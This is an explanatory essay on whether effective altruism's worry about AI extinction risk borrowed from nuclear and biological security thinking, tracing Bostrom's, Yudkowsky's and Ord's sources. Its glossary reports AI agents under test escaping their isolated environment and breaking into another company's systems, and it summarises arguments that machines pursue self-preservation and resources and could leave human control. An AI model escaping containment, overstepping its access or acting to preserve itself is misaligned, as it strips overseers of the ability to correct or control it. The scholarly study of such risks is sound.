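# Whether effective altruism's concern with existential risk from AI draws on national-security thinking about nuclear and biological risk

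## The question and the two traditions it compares

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, organised from about 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their resources. Many of them consider artificial intelligence (AI) one of the gravest threats to humanity's survival, usually alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Governments had planned against nuclear and biological weapons for decades before the movement existed, and had developed institutions, a vocabulary and habits of analysis for that purpose. The question is whether effective altruists' concern with AI draws on this earlier work.

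Effective altruism (EA) took some of its ideas about existential risk from AI from national-security thinking about nuclear and biological risk. This influence is easiest to find in proposals for governing AI and in methods for testing AI models, and hardest to find in the core worry that a machine might escape its makers' control, which is older than both the movement and the atomic bomb. Influence has run the other way too, since people who came to the subject through EA have helped bring AI risk into government policy. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces the current feud between the movement and the White House to a post in which the US Department of Defense proclaimed "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

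### Effective altruism and its neighbours

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) divided the movement he had helped to found into two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and acting on the findings. "Good" roughly means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. The movement's early work concerned global poverty, where donors could often rely on randomised trials. MacAskill denied that the movement depends on such trials alone, and gave the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that no trial can settle. Answering it requires other methods, and security analysts are one possible source of them.

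An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even though humanity would survive. The term "global catastrophic risk" is broader and covers any risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered after it killed tens of millions of people.

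Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than the deaths it would involve, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. However, many people in the effective altruism movement reject longtermism, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit*, and more than 60 per cent of the grant money from associated organisations between 2012 and 2023 went to global health and development. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, said AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that it would be false to equate it with effective altruism. A large and conspicuous part of the movement is therefore concerned with AI.

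That part arrived at AI by comparing causes, asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem is. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the academic study of existential risk, report that this exercise led many longtermists to AI safety, though not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Few people were working on AI, while many were already working on nuclear security and climate change. This reasoning treats nuclear risk as a more crowded field and does not draw on ideas from it.

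The rationalist community is one of two other groups that overlap with the movement. It grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its members try to reason better about evidence and probability. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, credits rationalists with much of EA's focus on AI. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* traces EA to three sources: applied ethics, evidence-based philanthropy, and early research on AI's long-term impact at what is now Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That list includes no defence ministry or strategic institute, but this is weak evidence against a national-security influence because neither reporter was looking for one.

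The other group is AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people want. Some came to the work through EA or rationalism. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made their careers in machine learning and voiced alarm later. The Centre for Effective Altruism says people inspired by EA played a large part in building the field, including early work on a training method in which people rate a model's answers, but the Centre has a stake in that claim. An Economist leader, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, describes effective altruists and rationalists as having blended. This makes it hard to tell who borrowed an idea, because rationalists may have already borrowed it ten years before effective altruists seem to have done so.

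### State planners and nuclear-age dissenters

The people who thought hardest about nuclear and biological weapons after 1945 belonged to more than one school. Some worked in the national-security community, which consists of the officials, military officers, intelligence staff and defence analysts whose job is to protect a state from threats. They have relied chiefly on deterrence and non-proliferation to guard against nuclear attack. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop the weapons from spreading, and its main instrument is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their work against disease, called biodefence, includes watching for outbreaks, stockpiling vaccines and controlling who may handle dangerous pathogens.

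National-security analysts also commonly assess a threat as the product of capability and intent, so if either is zero, there is no threat. Britain has warheads that could destroy American cities, but American planners do not count it as a threat because they see no intent. A cult that wants to release smallpox but cannot obtain the virus has intent without capability.

The nuclear-age dissenters were scientists, writers and philosophers who warned of nuclear extinction and mostly opposed official nuclear policy. Beard and Torres follow the scientists among them from 1945, when veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein, the geneticist Hermann Muller and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with most people dying slowly from radioactive particles. The Pugwash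 conferences on science and world affairs followed in 1957. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their study of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail worldwide. That same year, the philosopher John Somerville founded a society for the prevention of "nuclear omnicide".

Dissenters and planners disagreed on policy. Einstein wanted a supranational organisation to be the sole owner of nuclear weapons, whereas governments' practice of deterrence presupposes national arsenals. Governments paid for civil defence, but Beard and Torres note that concerned scientists often opposed it, partly because they doubted it would work and partly because they saw a trade-off with reducing the danger at its source. Officials classify information, while Beard and Bronson (2023), drawing lessons from the history of existential risk, recommend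 making research findings public. These disagreements reflect different views of what needs protecting, since planners are responsible for a single state and the dissenters spoke for all of humanity.

Some people crossed between the two traditions. The founders of the *Bulletin* had worked on the bomb. Sagan argued his case in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal with many readers in government, and Beard and Torres relate that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. A person's employer is therefore a poor guide to their tradition, and people have to be classified by the arguments they made.

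The answer to the question depends on this division. An effective altruist who builds an argument on the Russell–Einstein manifesto draws on people of the nuclear age who thought national-security policy was leading to disaster, and so does not draw on national-security thinking. A proposal for international inspectors at AI data centres, modelled on the inspection of nuclear plants, draws partly on official arms control. The division is less clear in biology, where the same specialists often advise governments, run university centres and criticise official policy.

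### Terms that recur

- *Deterrence* means preventing an act by threatening a cost that outweighs its benefit to the actor. A submarine that could still fire its missiles after a surprise attack gives an enemy a reason not to attack.
- A *security dilemma* arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. If a state builds a shield against missiles, its rival may fear for its own deterrent and build more missiles.
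- *Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, for instance, supplied Libya with equipment for enriching uranium.
- *Dual-use* describes whatever people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends. Beard and Torres give the example of CRISPR gene editing, which might slow ageing and might also help someone to make an unnaturally dangerous pathogen.
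- *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims other than those its developers or users intended. In an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002, a machine with orders to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.
- *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A limited and temporary case came to light in July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was testing had got out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards.
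- *Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI model, compared with other available resources. A would-be poisoner who learns from a chatbot only what a library book would have taught has gained none.

### Four tests of influence

"Drawing on" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. The plainest is explicit acknowledgement, where an author credits nuclear or biological thinkers at the point where the argument depends on them. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, in the version of Leo (2022), quotes the EA philosopher Toby Ord as writing that existential risk was a highly influential idea in the twentieth century, but that "it all happened under the banner of nuclear war". Ord openly acknowledges ancestry here, but the quotation does not by itself establish which ancestors he had in mind, and the wiki's related entries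 include both the Russell–Einstein manifesto and nuclear security. Applying this test means checking who is credited and for what, because authors also cite famous names for show.

Showing transmission through people or institutions would require different evidence, such as careers, grants, joint authorship or shared workplaces. One example is the support that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to EA, has given to biosecurity research. A grant from 2016 cannot explain a worry that its donors already had in 2010, though it may explain what they did about the worry later. Contact also does not prove that an idea passed between the two traditions, or in which direction.

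A borrowed method counts as an influence only if the argument's conclusion would not follow without it. Beard and Torres describe one candidate, which they call the etiological approach. Researchers using it sort risks by their main cause, trace the chain from trigger to catastrophe (nuclear war, then firestorms, then soot in the stratosphere, then famine) and look for a link to break. Beard and Torres hold that the first scholars of existential risk largely took this approach from the concerned scientists, a few of whom, notably the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, joined the new field themselves. If that is right, the argument does depend on the method, which came from scientists raising an alarm rather than from state planners. But epidemiologists and safety engineers trace causes in much the same way, so the claim of descent depends on the people who brought the method into the new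 field.

Last, a writer may add a comparison later to persuade readers. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. One sentence left no room for an argument, so the comparison could only indicate how seriously readers should take the risk. This is one form of the nuclear analogy, the use of nuclear weapons, their history or their governance as a model for thinking about AI. Showing that a comparison was added later requires an earlier version of the same argument without it. Such a finding counts against the idea that the concern originated in the nuclear case, though the comparison may still have shaped how the public and officials received the concern.

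Resemblance alone meets none of these tests, because two groups can resemble each other by drawing on a common source. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, traces the idea of extinction to the Enlightenment. Geologists found that the Earth had a catastrophic past, demographers began to treat humanity as one precarious species among others, and the mathematics of probability gave people a way to assess distant hazards. Defence analysts and effective altruists both inherited these ideas.

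Both traditions inherited the idea of expected value, which can explain some of their similarity. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, more than a certain disaster that kills one million. Anyone who reasons this way will pay attention to improbable catastrophes, with or without the influence of nuclear strategists.

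### Worry about machines before effective altruism

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1863 | The novelist Samuel Butler writes that machines will one day hold supremacy over the world |
| 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Japan; Manhattan Project scientists start the *Bulletin* |
| 1951 | The mathematician Alan Turing writes that people should expect machines to take control |
| 1955 | Russell, Einstein and others issue their manifesto |
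| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion" |
| 1983 | Sagan and colleagues publish on nuclear winter |
| 2000 | The computer scientist Bill Joy warns of robotics, nanotechnology and engineered plagues; Yudkowsky co-founds the institute that later becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks |
| 2009 | MacAskill and Ord launch Giving What We Can, a pledge to give to effective charities |
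| 2011 | Seventeen people in a new organisation choose the name "effective altruism" |

Butler, writing four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, thought of machines as a rival line of evolution. Turing's reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He added the condition that the first machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

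Turing and Good had worked together as codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime cipher centre, so they had a personal link to a security institution. That link is weak evidence that security thinking shaped their arguments, because neither argument needs an enemy, a weapon or a deterrent. Both men instead acknowledged a debt to fiction. Turing referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction.

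The worry became organised around 2000. Beard and Torres trace it to transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to surpass the limits of human biology and gradually saw that the machines they hoped for could also destroy everyone. Torres is a critic of longtermism, and an origin in utopian enthusiasm suits that criticism, but the dates support the account. Joy's essay grouped superintelligent robots with engineered plagues nine years before Giving What We Can was founded, and effective altruists inherited that grouping. If nuclear or biological security thinking helped to start the worry about AI, it must have done so before 2009, among transhumanists and rationalists. What effective altruists borrowed later can explain only how the worry spread, how they argued for it and what they proposed to do.

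## What the founding texts on existential risk cite

If thinking about nuclear or biological risk reached the transhumanists and rationalists before 2009, some of it should appear in their references. But an author may cite a source for a fact about plutonium, a moral premise or just an example that readers will recognise, and an argument can often hold without its examples.

### From the first bomb to Parfit

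The line starts with a calculation inside a weapons programme. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the design of an atomic bomb, asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the fire might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report of 1946. They compared how fast nitrogen reactions could heat a patch of hot air with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data behind it were limited.

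In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had come out above roughly three in a million. The figure comes from her article, written seventeen years after the event, and Bethe later wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there had never been any chance of it. If we take the limit at face value, three in a million in a world of about 2.3 billion people comes to some 7,000 expected deaths, which a government at war might well accept. The expected loss is far greater if it includes everyone who would have lived later, and Buck's account doesn't make clear which loss Compton had in mind.

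The scientists who did this calculation worked for a state, but they were asking whether a device would do something much worse than its designers intended, not what an enemy might do. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe this as apparently the first scientific concern that nuclear weapons could end humanity, and one that the scientists quickly dismissed. Political dissent later came from the same laboratories. In June 1945, a group of the project's scientists put forward the Franck report, which predicted a dangerous and costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan.

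The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 rests on expert authority. Its signatories told readers that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was now possible, and that the best authorities agreed a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The double hedge was deliberate, because Russell claimed only that nobody competent could rule out extinction, not that it was likely. He thought this was reason enough for governments to give up war itself. Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash conferences that grew out of the manifesto with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Some of the arms control that officials later practised therefore began with people who opposed their policies, so a later author who cites a treaty may be drawing on both groups.

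Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), first published in *The New Yorker*, took much of its evidence on blast, fallout and the ozone layer from official or officially sponsored studies and used it to argue against official policy. Schell admitted that science could not settle whether a full nuclear war would kill everyone. Because extinction would be permanent, he argued, humanity has no right to risk it and should give its possibility the same moral weight as a certainty. He also distinguished two losses that earlier writers had treated as one, the deaths of the living and a "second death" that prevents all future generations from existing. Deterrence seemed contradictory to him because it tries to secure survival by threatening the act that would end it.

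Carl Sagan put a number on the second loss. In his *Foreign Affairs* article of 1983 he assumed a constant population of around five billion, lifetimes of a hundred years, and ten million years as a typical run for a successful species:

5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion people yet to come

By that count, extinction is about a million times worse than a nuclear war that kills 500 million people. Sagan presented the figure to the foreign-policy establishment, but he used it to argue that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level at which a war could cause nuclear winter.

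A year later the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent almost all of human history. By Sagan's figure, that would mean the loss of 500 trillion future lives, more than a hundred thousand times the roughly 4.7 billion people the first war would have killed in 1984.

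Parfit's argument uses nuclear war as its example, but a plague that killed 99 or 100 per cent of people would serve equally well. He cites Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who wrote long before nuclear weapons existed, as his authority for calling extinction the worst of crimes. Later readers have generalised the argument beyond nuclear war. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* uses Parfit to illustrate the point that nearly all of the severity of some global catastrophes lies in their effects on the long-term future.

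### Good, Leslie and the route to machines

I. J. Good's 1965 paper, from which later authors took the idea of an intelligence explosion, belongs to a different literature. It opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Most of the paper is about how groups of brain cells might come to represent concepts and how a machine could copy them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later short statement of their case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, begins with Good and then cites the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, starts its history of the field with Turing.

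Turing borrowed from nuclear physics once, in 1950, when he compared most human minds to an atomic pile below critical size. An idea introduced to such a mind from outside sets off a few others, and then the disturbance dies away. He suggested that a few minds were above critical size and asked whether a machine could be too. He used the comparison to illustrate creativity and drew no warning from it.

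John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) brings together the nuclear and computing literatures. Leslie, a philosopher with an interest in cosmology, surveyed nuclear war, germ warfare, nanotechnology and intelligent computers, along with the ethics of letting humanity die out. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord credits Leslie with widening the subject from nuclear war to human extinction in general, and adds that Bostrom took the next step after reading him. Bostrom and Ćirković thank Leslie in the preliminary pages of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) "for stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago".

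Leslie is best known, however, for the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and which did not come from the nuclear debate. In this argument, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Beard and Torres put the number of people so far at between 60 and 100 billion. Suppose you are about the 100 billionth. If there will be 200 billion people in all, the chance of drawing exactly your place is one in 200 billion. If there will be 100 trillion, it is one in 100 trillion, or 500 times smaller. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1 per cent chance and the larger one 99 per cent should then raise the smaller total's chance to about 83 per cent. Outsiders are generally sceptical of this, as Beard and Torres acknowledge. The argument raises the odds of doom from every cause, without singling out nuclear weapons or AI.

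### Bostrom's reference list

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which later authors treat as the start of the field, brought these strands together. He had already tried the paper out on transhumanists and nanotechnology enthusiasts. In a 2001 message, also titled *Existential Risks*, to the Extropians, an online list for transhumanists, he announced a version that he had given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and would give again at the Transvision conference in Berlin.

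The paper grades risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the new term "existential risk" for those that are both global and terminal. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that this definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and relegates historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. However, Parfit's comparison had already treated extinction as a separate order of loss.

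Bostrom lists 104 references. Sorted by the passage they support, they look like this:

| Subject of the passage | Whom Bostrom cites |
| --- | --- |
| Danger of nuclear war in the Cold War | Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis; Leslie; the philosopher Hilary Putnam, for a remark by John von Neumann |
| Possible extinction through nuclear war | Leslie, for the world's stock of plutonium |
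| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Eric Drexler and other nanotechnologists; Mark Gubrud, on arms races |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | The roboticist Hans Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom himself |
| Engineered pathogens | The US National Intelligence Council; reports on a modified mousepox virus |
| Threats and bargaining between states | The strategist Thomas Schelling |
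| Weight of future generations | Economists who write on discounting, Schelling among them |

Bostrom cites eight works in the passage on superintelligence, none of which concerns nuclear weapons, biological weapons or defence. The danger he describes is that a programmer will mistakenly give a powerful machine the wrong goal. In a note, he calls it extremely unlikely that humanity will lose a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, the scenario a military analyst would recognise most easily.

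Bostrom draws on official strategy when he discusses nanotechnology. Gubrud had argued that molecular manufacturing would be worse than nuclear weapons on two measures from arms-control theory: arms-race instability, in which each side has overriding reasons to build more, and crisis instability, in which each has overriding reasons to strike first. Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state may deliberately run a risk of accidental war because a rival who cannot be sure that events will stay under control has a reason to back down. Bostrom relies on this idea to answer an engineer's objection that careful design could make a nanotechnological accident very improbable. He replies that states in a contest might choose to make their systems risky anyway. A later note on managing nanotechnology also cites David Jeremiah, a retired American admiral who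 had been vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Bostrom cites hardly anyone in the passage that reads most like a defence paper. In it he imagines that dangerous nanotechnology is about to spread to "rogue nations", hate groups and lone psychopaths, and argues that a coalition of states could be justified in a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused regulation. This vocabulary was current in Washington at the time. He wrote the passage before September 2001 and afterwards added a note saying that American defence priorities had since moved the way he wanted, towards spending on counter-terrorism, civil defence and disease monitoring. Yet he also warns that humanity cannot necessarily rely on national-security policies that grew out of other dangers. He wants security policy to shift gradually from unilateral national strength to an integrated international system, a position closer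 to Einstein's than to the Pentagon's. He says he has nothing to add to the strategic literature on nuclear war.

Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology exist. No arms controller would propose the same for a weapon. Good had opened his paper with much the same hope, but he is not in Bostrom's reference list.

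Bostrom's paper does not cite Russell, Schell, Sagan or Parfit, but it contains some of their reasoning. Bostrom counts nuclear war as an existential risk because we cannot be sure it would not exterminate us, and Schell had made this case at length twenty years earlier. Bostrom may have taken this argument from Leslie, whose chapter on the ethics of extinction he refers readers to, or arrived at it alone. He also uses the first atomic test, without giving a reference, to argue that a risk can be worth acting on even if it turns out not to be real. We now know that the explosion could not have ignited the air, he writes, but the test was still an existential risk because what counts is the best estimate available when people have to decide.

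Parfit is cited later, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Bostrom argues there that on many theories of value, even small reductions in net existential risk have enormous expected value, and the journal version quotes Parfit's comparison of peace and the two wars. The comparison supports an argument Bostrom had already made without it.

### From Matheny to *The Precipice*

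*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007, turned the idea into a cost calculation. Its author, Jason Matheny, later worked in American intelligence research. He used asteroids as his example because their frequency is fairly well known. He assumed that an impact large enough to kill everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this century, that a $20 billion defence would halve that chance, and that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion. The defence would then save an expected eight billion years of life, at $2.50 each. Matheny extended Sagan's multiplication by including a probability and dividing the cost by the result. This is a health economist's method, and the example involves no adversary whose intentions a security analyst could assess.

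Baum (2009), reviewing *Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed the recent literature as Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, the judge Richard Posner, Matheny and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, none of them a strategist. The book itself, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, does include specialists in nuclear and biological security. The editors put the chapters on nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and biosecurity under hostile acts, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI under unintended consequences, with climate change. In his foreword, Rees begins with H. G. Wells and the *Bulletin*, discusses nuclear and biological dangers for pages, and mentions AI in a couple of sentences, one of which echoes Good. His call to "think the unthinkable" also echoes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, but he compares weighing small chances of disaster to buying insurance.

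In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite" on AI as a global risk. He drew on evolutionary biology to argue that people wrongly expect any intelligence to resemble a human one, and on computability theory to argue that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, so engineers must restrict themselves to designs they understand. He most feared a catastrophe that nobody wanted, in which people confidently press a button that does something quite different from what they believe it does.

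The chapter contains one long nuclear example. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists needed hours and weeks to split a handful of nuclei. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining reactor. The team had raised a quantity called *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Yudkowsky applied *k* to a machine that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 others, the series fades, and one initial improvement yields about 1,670 in total (1 ÷ 0.0006). If each leads to 1.0006, as in Fermi's reactor, the series grows without limit, doubling roughly every 1,160 steps. A tiny change in the machine could therefore turn a long period of slow progress into runaway growth.

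Good had already argued for runaway self-improvement without comparing it to a reactor. Yudkowsky's reactor example adds a threshold and a warning that slow research progress is little evidence of how fast a self-improving program will improve once it works. Such a program may not have anything like a constant *k*, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, while uranium atoms do not become harder to split in that way. Yudkowsky took the example from reactor physics, which Turing had already applied to human minds, and it involves no adversary or deterrent.

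Some of these authors approached the dissenters directly. *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny, appeared in the *Bulletin* in September 2008, the day before the first beam circulated in the Large Hadron Collider. It opened with the fear that the collider might create a black hole, then turned to the Doomsday Clock, which the magazine has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The clock tied the paper's subject to a symbol that readers of a nuclear magazine already knew.

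Bostrom's widely read 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, discusses strategy more than his 2002 paper does. To judge whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, he tabulated how long rival states took to match one another's fission bombs, hydrogen bombs, satellites and missiles. That evidence matters to his conclusions about races, but his case for misalignment does not depend on it. To explain why a machine might turn on its makers, he argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The second argument builds on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

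Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) discusses the dissenters at the greatest length. Ord dates the dangerous period of human history from the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, recounts the atmospheric calculation, and discusses Russell, Schell, Sagan and Parfit as people who saw early what was at stake. The book is partly a history, and EA's concern with AI was already well established when he wrote it. It is therefore good evidence of which earlier thinkers the movement claims as predecessors, but weaker evidence of how the movement first formed its views.

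### Three waves and the banner of nuclear war

Beard and Torres give a different history. They date existential-risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's paper and divide it into three waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods. The first combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it increases total wellbeing in the universe. Its scholars defined disaster as the loss of humanity's potential and relied on causal chains and on arguments such as Leslie's. The second wave grew out of EA and longtermism. Its scholars ranked problems by expected value, and in 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy brought in the third wave. They ask what makes societies vulnerable and are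 less inclined to sort risks by a single cause. Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not social groups and that many scholars have moved between them.

Ord's remark that twentieth-century discussion of existential risk all happened "under the banner of nuclear war" seems to support the opposite view. Beard, who co-wrote the three-wave history, has also supported it, writing with Bronson that the "true foundation" of the study of existential risk belongs to scientists and philosophers working during and shortly after the Second World War. Bronson was head of the *Bulletin* when she wrote that, which may have influenced the judgement, much as Torres's opposition to longtermism may have influenced the three-wave history.

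Bostrom's 2002 paper provides evidence on both claims. Its definition of existential risk includes something no nuclear dissenter would have put there, as we would expect if transhumanism shaped the paper. Three of its four kinds of existential disaster, called crunches, shrieks and whimpers, are ways of missing or spoiling a future of technologically enhanced "posthumans". Even a peaceful world that stopped developing would count as a catastrophe, a conclusion that nothing in Russell or Schell leads to. The remaining kind, bangs, covers sudden extinction and includes nuclear war, which Bostrom places second in his rough order of probability, after the misuse of nanotechnology. Third is the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, and superintelligence is fourth.

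Bostrom's estimate of future lives shows the same mixture. Beard and Torres recount how, in 2003, he multiplied ten trillion stars by ten billion people each to get 10²³ lives a century in our supercluster of galaxies, then raised the total to 10³⁸ by counting simulated minds on planet-sized computers. Sagan had done the same multiplication, and Bostrom may or may not have taken it from him, but the stars and the simulated people come from transhumanism.

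Ord is right about the general culture, where for forty years discussion of the end of humanity was mostly about nuclear weapons. The three-wave account better fits the references of the group that began to worry about AI. The two accounts are compatible, because an idea's age doesn't prove that these writers got it from the people who first held it.

### Whose ideas they were

The dissenters mainly supplied a judgement about stakes. Within three years of one another, and with nuclear war in view, Schell, Sagan and Parfit argued that extinction is a different order of loss because it also destroys humanity's future. Effective altruists rely on this claim when they rank AI above problems that are killing people now, but it is not evidence that AI is likely to kill anyone. Since Parfit could base the claim on Sidgwick, nuclear weapons seem more like the reason philosophers returned to the idea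 than its source.

Official strategists supplied ideas about rivalry, such as Schelling's on risky threats, and the evidence about how quickly states copy one another's weapons. The founding texts rely on this material wherever they discuss nanotechnology or states in a race, and they use the American intelligence forecast in a similar way when they discuss engineered viruses. The passages about a machine with the wrong goal cite none of these sources. They cite people from robotics, computer science, science fiction and the transhumanist lists.

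Two of the nuclear borrowings, the atmospheric calculation and Fermi's pile, belong to neither camp. Both come from the physics of the bomb project and concern a device that might go further than its makers expected. This is the part of the nuclear record closest to the worry about AI, and little of it comes from the people who planned how to use the weapons.

Reference lists don't capture every influence. People who grew up during the Cold War were familiar with the idea that human beings could destroy themselves with a machine of their own making, so they didn't need to cite a source for it. When Bostrom wanted to show that people can at least imagine such a disaster, he cited Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and the film *Dr Strangelove*. This kind of influence is real, but it comes from fiction as much as from defence ministries.

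## How the two kinds of argument compare

A writer on AI can reason like a national-security strategist without citing one, so this section compares the arguments premise by premise. Effective altruists and national-security strategists both plan for disasters that have never happened. They differ on whom they want to protect and what they expect to cause the harm, and their views are most alike on how rivals behave.

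### From Kahn's table to extinction

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Many people in the late 1950s believed that a nuclear war would kill everyone or leave nothing worth living for. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, replied that it would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but still a limited one. His book *On Thermonuclear War* followed in 1960, with a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

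| Americans dead | Years to economic recovery |
| --- | --- |
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so the bottom row describes a country that loses almost nine people in ten and recovers within a century. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and concluded that most could still lead normal and happy lives. A Hoover Institution note on the book quotes his remark that "disasters come in very different sizes". If so, a government can influence how large a disaster is. Shelters that cut deaths from 80 million to 40 million would also shorten rebuilding by thirty years.

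The recovery column was always the weaker one. Two decades later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain what a nuclear war would do to civilians. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), OTA's report, covers economic and political disruption as well as blast and radiation. It gives high and low casualty estimates as shares of the national population, but admits that nobody could assess the survivors' longer-term prospects (Atomic Archive copy). These depended on food and medical supplies, and on how quickly people could adapt to a society they didn't recognise. Neither Kahn nor the OTA allowed for nuclear winter, which scientists had yet to describe.

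Kahn's table has no row for extinction, and he couldn't have added one in the same form because there would be no recovery time to enter. He was also counting only Americans, whereas existential-risk writers count all of humanity, including people who don't exist yet. They therefore follow Parfit in treating extinction as a different kind of loss from a disaster that leaves survivors.

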